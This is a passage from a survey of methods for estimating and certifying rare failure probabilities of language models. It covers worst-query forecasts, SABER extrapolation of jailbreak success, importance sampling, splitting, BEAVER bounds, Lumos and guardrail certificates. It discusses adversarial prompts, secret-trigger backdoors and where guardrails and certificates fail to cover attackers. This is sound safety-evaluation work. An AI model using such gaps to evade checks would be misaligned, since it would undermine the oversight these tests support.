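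The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of a great many draws approximately follows one of three standard shapes, and the straight line assumes one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues choose this shape by analogy with how regularly a model's prediction error falls during training. The analogy is only suggestive, so the method has to be judged by how well it forecasts.

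### How good the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 requests for hazardous technical information and had a model write 100,000 prompts for each. They tested two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Haiku, and their base models. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 or more.

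The baseline assumed that the scores of all the prompts, not just the highest, followed a bell curve. The errors in the table are average differences in the base-10 logarithm, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

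An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72 percent of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and the tester can't tell which from the forecast.

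The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. This matters because an underestimate is normally the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error by 0.68, but the bell curve's by only 0.08.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled outputs. They took 100 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted an output as a failure if it contained a certain keyword. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst test prompt would remain the worst. The 0.17 isn't really comparable with the much larger error of 1.7, because many of the failure probabilities in the smaller test were large enough to measure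 with a few hundred outputs, which left less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

The largest simulated deployments that Jones and colleagues used for aggregate risk contained 500,000 prompts, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000 for each request. They went no larger because checking forecasts against real measurements for millions or billions of prompts would have cost too much. No experiment has confirmed that the line stays straight as far as billions of prompts, although extending it that far adds only a few steps to the table above.

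### An outside test of the line

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for the worst of another 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

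They divide the error into several parts. One is noise from the small number of high scores. With ten points, the usual way of assigning ranks makes the line too steep on average, which tends to make forecasts too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34 percent of the time. Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if dangerous prompts become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare faster.

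The most serious problem arises when the test misses a whole kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to an unusual and dangerous kind. A test of 500 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 50,000 contains about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a better method of fitting a line to them would not help.

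The method may have done better in the original experiments because the prompts were similar. Jones and colleagues generated all the main prompts for each request from a single instruction, so those prompts were probably more alike than messages from real users. An offensive first word is a minor harm, but it is enough to show that the line does not always hold for language models.

Schwarzer and Niekum take the unusual approach of changing the model instead of the forecast. They split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, calculate the forecast error, and fine-tune the model to reduce it. In their two main experiments, fine-tuning reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model guards a password and about 14 in a maze with traps.

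Training a model to be more predictable can make it less safe. In an early version of the training, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The solution was to ignore any change that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. Another version, meant to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on WildChat by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

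### Predicting more attempts at the same requests

SABER, the method of Feng and colleagues, instead estimates how many of the same requests will have succeeded after more attempts. This depends on how the per-attempt success probability θ varies between requests, and SABER models this variation with a Beta distribution.

Suppose request i has c_i successes in n attempts, and there are K requests. SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, by maximizing

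$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log B(c_i+\alpha,\;n-c_i+\beta)-K\log B(\alpha,\beta)$$

This is a Beta-binomial fit, because θ follows a Beta distribution and the number of successes for a given θ follows a binomial distribution. Its main advantage over the plug-in formula is that it gives a nonzero chance of success to a request that hasn't succeeded yet.

There are two ways to predict the success rate at a larger number of attempts N. One puts both fitted parameters into the large-N formula:

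$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}@N}=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}$$

The other is the anchored estimator, which starts from the success rate already measured at n attempts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}@N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If ASR@100 is 73.6 percent and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.264 × 0.398, or 89.5 percent. The fit now determines only how fast the remaining failures decline, so an error in β affects the prediction less. This version did best in most of Feng and colleagues' tests where every request had the same number of attempts. When the number of attempts varied between requests, the first version was sometimes better.

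With 100 attempts per request, the anchored estimator predicted ASR@1000 well, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, but it tended to understate the attacker's success. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The worst prediction was 82.5 percent, when the true rate was 88.6 percent.

Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 requests it was 2.9. Kazdan and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of fit and added a rule for giving some problems more attempts than others, to get better estimates from the same total number of attempts.

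SABER predicts success after many attempts, which depends on the hardest requests, where θ is close to zero. The line fitted by Jones and colleagues predicts worst-query risk, which depends on the most dangerous prompts, where p is unusually high. Because these are opposite ends of a distribution, a good fit at one end is little evidence of a good fit at the other.

### Making failures more common

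A tester can also draw from a distribution in which failures are frequent and give each failure a smaller weight. This is importance sampling. If D is the distribution of prompts that the tester cares about and q is the one actually used, then for a model with fixed outputs

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure on }x\}\right]$$

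A prompt that is a thousand times as common under q as under D gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every prompt that could cause a failure.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular token. The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and always used greedy decoding. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts through each model for each of eight prompt distributions. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

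Two versions of importance sampling have been tested. The first treats each position in the prompt separately and samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score. The second moves from prompt to prompt by changing one token at a time, and favours whole prompts that give the target a high score. The second version can find combinations of tokens that only work together, and it did better on the larger models.

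Another method does not require finding a failing prompt. It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits each set of activations into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the target. From n real prompts, this gives n² artificial combinations, enough to cover the whole range of probabilities in the experiment. However, the method assumes that the two parts are independent.

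Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding failures, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input with a given output. The probability of each output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger presents the same difficulty, which is the best reason to keep working on the less accurate method.

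Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same setting and found problems in the scoring. Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q of a true probability p as

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

The formula gives underestimates a larger error: an estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, and the searches often return zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using tokens whose true probabilities they knew, but a tester wouldn't know these probabilities in practice.

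Parulekar and Liu replaced the formula with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set the penalty for underestimating. They also found that the independence assumption made the activation method overestimate rare events. Their method drops this assumption and was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the activation method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

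That is a reasonable way to choose between two estimators, but a tendency to overestimate is a poor safety margin unless its size is known. Schwarzer and Niekum make a similar point about forecasts and suggest adding a deliberate margin to an accurate forecast. The experiments by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu also use single tokens from tiny models, so they don't show how well these methods would estimate the chance of a harmful answer from a chatbot.

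### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt. They make a less safe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample answers from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

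For example, suppose the only harmful answer has probability 0.0001 under the original and 0.5 under the copy. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the average over all 500 is about 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the original instead, there would be a 95 percent chance that none were harmful.

They tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests in plain wording. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 sampled outputs per request, 74 percent of the requests had at least one output that the judge called harmful. Some of these may be false alarms, since the judge had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. Estimates from the less safe copies mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

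Angell and colleagues made this comparison only for requests where ordinary sampling had found at least one harmful output. The agreement therefore doesn't confirm the much smaller probabilities they also report, some below one in a billion.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. Suppose the original model has a second harmful answer with probability 0.001, but the copy produces it only once in a million times. In 500 samples, the tester will almost certainly miss this answer and report 0.0001 instead of the true 0.0011. If the answer appears once, its weight is 1,000 and the estimate jumps to about 2, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually too low by a factor of 11. A copy is therefore of little use if it is unsafe in a different way from the original.

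Estimating p with little compute let researchers measure it for many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 0.19. So a very low p for one wording is weak evidence about the request as a whole.

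They then used 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk of the rest. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with p(x) no greater than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The predictions were close, but the split was random, so almost every request had rewordings in both groups. The result shows that one can make forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than making them for new requests.

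### Approaching a failure in stages

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to ordinary mistakes on tests that models have nearly mastered. Such mistakes tend to cluster in certain kinds of question, so a program can learn which kinds and sample them more often. For models that were wrong between 0.1 and 0.01 percent of the time, the estimates had a standard error of about 1 percent of the error rate. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions for the same precision. "Five nines" means 99.999 percent reliability, or an error rate of 0.001 percent, so these models still made mistakes at least ten times as often.

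Splitting is another way to reach rare failures. It requires a score for how bad an output is, even when the output isn't yet a failure. The tester draws some prompts, keeps the worst tenth, makes small changes to those to get a new group that is at least as bad, and keeps the worst tenth again. If five rounds are needed and 30 percent of the last group are failures, the estimate is

$$0.1^5\times0.3=0.000003$$

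With 200 prompts in each group, this takes about 1,200 model calls, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 330,000 to expect a single failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to study very long and very repetitive answers. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so the study could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 along with ten open-weight models. Some estimates took only 200 calls. Splitting works well for length because a long answer is visibly closer than a short one to being very long. If a model always refuses until a secret phrase makes it comply, splitting has no such gradual signal to follow from one round to the next.

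Eshra and colleagues create each prompt with a formula that uses random numbers to select tokens from a separate model's vocabulary. This makes the distribution exact and repeatable, but the prompts probably look little like messages from users. Changing the separate model changed the estimates substantially. They say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't show how often people would see these failures.

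### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

Each method replaces some sampling with an assumption, and a change in the prompts affects each in its own way.

| Method | Assumption about rare failures | If deployment prompts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | none, if the draws are independent | the bound applies only to the tested distribution |
| Line of Jones and colleagues | the highest scores continue along a straight line | a new kind of dangerous prompt can lie far above the line |
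| SABER of Feng and colleagues | θ follows a Beta distribution across requests | α and β change with the requests |
| Prompt sampling of Wu and Hilton | the search reaches the prompts that matter | the tester must recalculate the weights, and may have missed new failures |
| Output sampling of Angell and colleagues | the less safe copy fails in the same ways as the original | p(x) still holds for the same prompt, but not for new ones |
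| Splitting of Eshra and colleagues | a gradual path leads to the failure | the estimate applies only to the chosen distribution |

Direct sampling can bound the failure probability even when some prompts are more common in deployment than in the test. If no prompt is more than r times as common, the overall failure probability is at most r times as high. Three million draws without a failure give a bound of one in a million, so with r = 1,000 the bound for deployment is one in 1,000. An attacker who always sends the same rare prompt can make r so large that the bound is useless.

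Extrapolation has no comparable limit on its error. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, the forecast's mean squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they took the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the other families. Jones and colleagues assumed throughout that test and deployment prompts had the same distribution, and they note that they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

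Better test prompts would help every method in the table. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, this improved the company's estimates of how often several GPT-5-series models would misbehave, and revealed new kinds of misbehaviour before release.

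Testing with realistic prompts still requires large samples, since a million replayed conversations without a failure give an upper bound of only three in a million on the failure rate. The conversations also come from people who were using the older model, so the test can't include the new kinds of requests people will make if the new model can do more.

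## Can a failure probability be bounded with a guarantee?

A Clopper–Pearson interval is a statistical guarantee. If a tester calculates 95 percent intervals for many prompts, up to one in twenty can be expected to miss the true value, and the tester can't tell which. A deterministic guarantee has no such error rate. A program can compute one from the token probabilities, which give the exact probability of any particular output. It adds up the probabilities of the outputs it has checked and treats the rest as undecided.

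### Adding up the known outputs

Wadhwa and colleagues' program BEAVER bounds the failure probability by growing a tree of partial outputs. Suppose a customer asks a support system for another customer's address, and the judge counts any answer that agrees to the request as a failure. One forward pass (a single run of the model, which gives the probability of every possible next token) shows three possible first words. Three more passes show how likely the answer is to end after each word.

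| First word | Probability | Chance that the answer ends there | Complete answer | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 88% | 0.44, safe | 0.06 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 60% | 0.18, safe | 0.12 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 15% | 0.03, unsafe | 0.17 |

After four passes, 62 percent of the probability is safe, 3 percent is unsafe and 35 percent is undecided. The undecided part could turn out to be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so the failure probability lies between 3 and 38 percent. In general, if S and U are the sets of complete outputs that the judge has found safe and unsafe,

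$$\sum_{o\in U}\mathbb{P}(o\mid x)\ \le\ p(x)\ \le\ 1-\sum_{o\in S}\mathbb{P}(o\mid x)$$

These limits hold whenever the program stops, and further work can only narrow them.

BEAVER always expands the most probable partial answer, which here is the one beginning with "Yes". It stops when every undecided answer has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance that the tester chooses. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that expands one partial answer per pass can reach this point in fewer passes. An answer can't become more probable as it gets longer, so if a partial answer has a probability above ε, all its beginnings do too. Any program has to expand all the partial answers above ε, and BEAVER expands only those.

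A small ε doesn't guarantee a narrow range, however. If 350 unfinished answers each have a probability of 0.001, 35 percent is still undecided.

Some failures are certain before the answer ends. If an answer must not contain the word "Yes", the whole "Yes" branch has already failed, because later words can't remove an earlier one. The lower limit rises from 3 to 20 percent and the undecided part shrinks to 18 percent. The program couldn't confirm failures early if the rule were that every answer must include a warning, since the warning might come at the end. With a ban on certain words, it can't confirm safety early, so the upper limit falls only as safe answers finish.

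Wadhwa and colleagues check for toxic text after every token. They check code at the end of each line or when it matches a listed pattern, assuming that an insecure line stays insecure whatever follows. They check for leaked email addresses only once the response is complete.

### What the bounds cost

The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with adversarial instructions. A prompt counted as risky if its failure probability was above 10 percent. The last column of the table gives the lower end of a 95 percent interval for the share of risky prompts, which varied between models.

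| Task | Longest response | Average passes per prompt | Prompts left undecided | Share risky, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 16 tokens | 19 | 6% | 43–48% |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 1,139 | 46% | 27–46% |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 538 | 21% | 14–90% |

The 42 percent quoted earlier comes from the paper's introduction, which gives it as the minimum share for all three tasks. These detailed results support it only for leaked addresses.

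Computing the bounds took about two minutes per prompt for code or toxic text, and under 25 minutes for a full set of 300 prompts with 32 running at once. The bounds were often wide. For toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds on the failure probability were 9 and 32 percent for Qwen3-4B, and 76 and 98 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the passes. On code, it found 1.2 times as many. On leaked addresses, the two programs gave nearly the same results, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

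The sampling program also had to produce a deterministic bound, so drawing the same response twice didn't help. A tester who accepts 95 percent confidence could do much better with the same samples. The budget of 2,500 passes is enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of them were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from about 38 to 62 percent, far above the 10 percent threshold. The comparison is therefore good evidence that BEAVER computes deterministic bounds efficiently, but it doesn't show that ordinary sampling is bad at finding risky prompts.

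Narrowing the bounds takes many more passes. For Qwen3-4B on code, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 39 percentage points with 219 passes per prompt, 25 with 1,161 and 15 with 6,126. The bounds are harder to narrow for longer responses because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each token, and a typical chatbot answer is far longer than 32 tokens.

Refusals are especially hard to certify as safe, because a model can phrase one in many ways that are each improbable. Wadhwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested reasoning models. These models' chains of intermediate steps are too long for the tree, so the researchers sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and used BEAVER only on the answer that followed each chain. In the toxicity test, 301 of the 500 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER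 could certify the answer as safe after only one of them and left most of the others undecided.

Rounding differences can affect even a deterministic bound. BEAVER's proof assumes that token probabilities are exact, but the server returned slightly different probabilities in two runs with identical settings, so the verdicts differed on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

### Lower bounds for very rare failures

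When a sample contains no failures, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is zero, so the sample can't rule out that the model never fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gets a positive lower limit by searching the tree of possible outputs for harmful answers.

Their program uses the model's internal activations to predict which unfinished answers are likely to become harmful, and expands those first. It adds up the exact probabilities of only the harmful answers it has found, so the total can't exceed the true failure probability. Bad predictions waste computation but don't invalidate this lower bound. Importance sampling from a less safe copy of the model also looks for harmful answers, but produces an estimate that can be too high or too low.

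These are the results at temperature 1, with the decoder choosing from the 20 most likely tokens and each method generating about 1,000 tokens in total:

| Model and request | Lower limit from sampling | Upper limit from sampling | Lower limit from guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, first request | 0 | 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second request | 0 | 9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
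| Llama 3.2 3B, third request | 0 | 11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens were enough for very few complete responses, only about 11 from Phi-4. The true probability for Phi-4 could lie anywhere in a range spanning 13 orders of magnitude, and even the narrowest range among the four cases spans five.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers that the model can't be certified as safe, which follows only if safety means a failure probability of exactly zero. If the decoder could choose any token, a positive lower limit on that probability would be unsurprising. The result shows that restricting the decoder to the 20 most likely tokens didn't exclude the harmful answers. But if Phi-4's true failure probability were 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a billion people could each send that prompt once a day for about 90 years before one failure was expected. In at least three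 of the four tests, the judge only looked for listed words, so it could count a response as harmful for naming a common software package.

A one-sided search can show that a model fails but not that it is safe. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) has the same limit. It builds a simplified model from the explored paths, so a result of zero in that simplified model doesn't prove that no failure exists.

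Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma 3 12B, their version identified 20 risky prompts on the toxic text task, compared with BEAVER's 47. On the code task, the figures were 13 and 18. The model fails often on these prompts, which favours BEAVER because it explores the most likely answers first. Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for failures too rare to find that way.

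### Bounds over many prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues define distributions of prompts in a language called Lumos, which represents the possible prompts as a graph. For a conversation, each node is a question, and links connect questions with similar meanings. The program takes a random walk through three nodes to create a three-turn conversation. For a driving test, the nodes include the car, the weather, and either a barrier or an empty road. The program chooses among them at random, and a simulator turns the result into a picture.

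If the judge retains information from earlier cases, or a tool reuses stored responses, the draws are no longer independent and the guarantee fails without any visible error.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that accept images on 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. Both models used greedy decoding, so only the scenes were random. The table gives 95 percent intervals for the probability of a wrong answer.

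| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava-1.5-7B | 4–11% | 38–50% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 12–22% | 90–97% |
| Must the car stop? | Llava-1.5-7B | 70–81% | 29–42% |
| Must the car stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 39–51% | 10–21% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava-1.5-7B | 27–42% | 37–52% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 12–24% | 9–19% |

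The intervals are 7 to 15 points wide, and halving the width would take about four times as many scenes.

The certificate counts a cautious wrong answer and a dangerous one equally as failures. In the scenes testing right turns in the rain, the road was always clear, so "yes" was always the right answer. Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result on these scenes a critical safety failure, but in their printed example the model advises against turning because of poor visibility, which is wrong under the test's rule but not reckless. Llava's answer that a car needn't stop for a barrier is much more worrying.

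Lumos can also pass each sampled prompt to BEAVER and average the resulting limits, adding a margin for sampling error. Chaudhary and colleagues did this for ten requests for private email addresses, each with 50 sets of adversarial instructions. On average, the probability of a leak was between 10 and 61 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and between 24 and 48 percent for Qwen3-4B. Sampling one response per prompt instead gave an interval of only 1 to 6 percent for both models.

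These intervals don't overlap, so they can't all describe the same quantity. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the sampled responses reflect the models' default decoding settings, while BEAVER covers every response the model could give. That may be part of the reason, but Wadhwa and colleagues found that changing the decoding settings altered at most 6 of 300 verdicts for Qwen3-4B on a similar privacy task, so there is probably another cause. Until someone finds it, the claim that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24 percent chance of leaking an address deserves some caution.

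### A bound on a system with a guardrail

Many deployed systems include a guardrail, a second model that checks the first one's output. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the risk of the combined system. The guardrail checks the answer one claim at a time. If it flags a claim, the system goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again.

The risk of a response is one minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe". Suppose the average risk on N test prompts is R̂. One upper limit on the true average is the value b above R̂ that solves

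$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{b}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-b}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With an average risk of 5 percent on 500 prompts and δ = 0.05, b is about 7.8 percent. A second formula, based on the binomial distribution, gives about 7.5 percent, and C-SafeGen uses the smaller limit. The wording of the theorem suggests that the limit applies to each response, but the proof concerns the average. A system with an average risk of 5 percent could still produce some responses with a risk close to 1.

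C-SafeGen tests several settings against a chosen risk level and keeps those that pass, correcting for multiple tests. In experiments on two Llama models with adversarial prompts, every setting certified for an average risk of 10 percent stayed below that level.

The main weakness is that the same guardrail filters the output and then scores it. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, it will let that harm through and give it a low risk score. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends heavily on the classifier's quality and coverage.

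They also state that filtering leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable answers unchanged, which isn't true in general. Suppose half of the original model's answers begin with claim A and half with claim B. Half of the continuations of A are unsafe and all continuations of B are safe, so one third of the model's safe answers begin with A. The filtered system retries only the flagged claim, so half of its answers still begin with A. This mistake doesn't affect the risk limit, which comes from testing the whole system.

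### What a certificate depends on

All of these bounds rely on a particular judge to decide what counts as a failure, so a validly proved bound can still be misleading about safety if the judge is wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks have the same problem because they use the same judges. Chaudhary and colleagues leave improving judges to separate research and let testers switch to a better judge when one appears. Both replies are reasonable, but neither corrects the judge's errors in an existing certificate.

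A certificate applies only to the decoding settings it was computed for. BEAVER's main results are for temperature 1. With greedy decoding, the number of risky code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 103 to 85, and no prompt stayed undecided. Greedy decoding can also raise a prompt's failure probability. If a model has three possible one-word answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only the first is a failure, the failure probability is 40 percent at temperature 1 and 100 percent with greedy decoding.

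The methods require different kinds of access, which limits who can check a certificate:

| Method | What it bounds | Chance of error | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | one prompt, from above and below | none, if the token probabilities are exact | token probabilities |
| Guided search of Nazeri and colleagues | one prompt, from below | none, if the token probabilities are exact | token probabilities and internal activations |
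| Lumos with sampled outputs | the average over a prompt distribution, from above and below | chosen by the tester | outputs only |
| C-SafeGen | the average risk of a guarded system, from above | chosen by the tester | outputs and guardrail scores |

Developers of closed models can run BEAVER on their own systems before release, but customers usually can't repeat the calculation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can repeat it, although fine-tuning the model changes its token probabilities and invalidates the old certificate.

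### Attackers outside the distribution

An upper limit on average risk gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the prompt, since an average of 0.1 percent still allows one prompt in 1,000 to fail every time. If the attacker writes a prompt that the distribution never produces, the certificate doesn't limit its failure probability. A deterministic bound on one prompt doesn't cover rewordings of it, and Angell and colleagues found that a new wording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

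A lower limit, however, still holds for an attacker who can choose any prompt. If the average failure probability over a distribution of prompts is at least 24 percent, at least one of those prompts must fail at least 24 percent of the time, and the attacker can choose that prompt. Certificates are therefore much more convincing as evidence that a model is vulnerable than as evidence that it is secure.

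The researchers mostly accept this limit. Wadhwa and colleagues restrict their guarantee to the tested weights and prompts, and recommend a distribution that covers known attacks and the contexts in which people will use the model. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of requests or attacks may compromise safety, and suggest certificates that adapt after deployment. Nazeri and colleagues' method covers only individual prompts so far, but they plan to extend it to distributions.

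Chaudhary and colleagues defend the statistical approach more firmly. They argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs, so a practical certificate has to measure how often a model fails over a chosen distribution. This is a good argument against demanding that no prompt ever fail, but an average failure rate still doesn't measure what a determined attacker can achieve. They also point out that a tester can easily add a new attack to a Lumos program and run it again. The new certificate then covers that attack, but only after someone has discovered it.

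## Is a failure probability per query meaningful?

Whether a failure probability per query is meaningful depends on who chooses the query. If the prompt, model and decoding settings are all fixed, a tester can measure the failure probability p(x). The average of p(x) over a specified stream of ordinary users' queries is the kind of failure rate that safety engineers have used for decades. But if an adversary picks prompts to cause failures, no average over prompts describes the risk.

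### One fixed prompt

Strictly speaking, ordinary software has no failure probability of its own. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random only because its environment supplies inputs unpredictably. A language model that samples its outputs is different because its output is still random when the input is fixed.

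Two laboratories can therefore check each other's value of p(x). If the true value is 0.03, one might find 26 failures in 1,000 outputs and the other 35, and sampling error would explain the difference. If the second found 80, the laboratories almost certainly tested different things. They may have used different judges, decoding settings or hidden instructions. Hidden instructions count as part of the prompt because the model receives them too.

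For an agent, the natural unit is a whole task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times to see how consistently an agent succeeded or failed. If there are T tasks and p̂_t is the share of successful runs on task t, their score is

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task scores 0.64, although their average success rates are the same. With only five runs per task, the second agent's score would average 0.71, so the measure slightly overstates consistency. Across 15 models released over about two years, consistency stayed low. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent judges its own chances of success, improved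 only slightly, even though the newer models were much more accurate.

### A stated stream of users

Safety engineers use the term probability of failure on demand, or PFD, for the chance that a system fails when it has to act. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of an emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, which has nothing to do until something else goes wrong. The calculation needs an operational profile P(x), which states how often each demand x occurs in use. For a language model, a demand can be a prompt, and

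$$\mathrm{PFD}=\sum_x P(x)\,p(x)$$

The failure probability per query is the joint failure probability from earlier, with inputs drawn from actual use instead of the perturbation distribution. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the version for deterministic software, where each demand contributes either 0 or 1 instead of p(x). The standard term covers only dangerous failures, so the comparison is exact only if the judge counts only those.

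*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If the PFD is known and the tasks are independent, that chance is (1 − PFD)^n for n tasks. A model with a PFD of 1 in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of completing 500 tasks without a failure. The method assumes that each task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to many agents. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to workflows with several agents. It estimates each agent's PFD on each kind of demand and combines the estimates according to how the workflow uses the agents.

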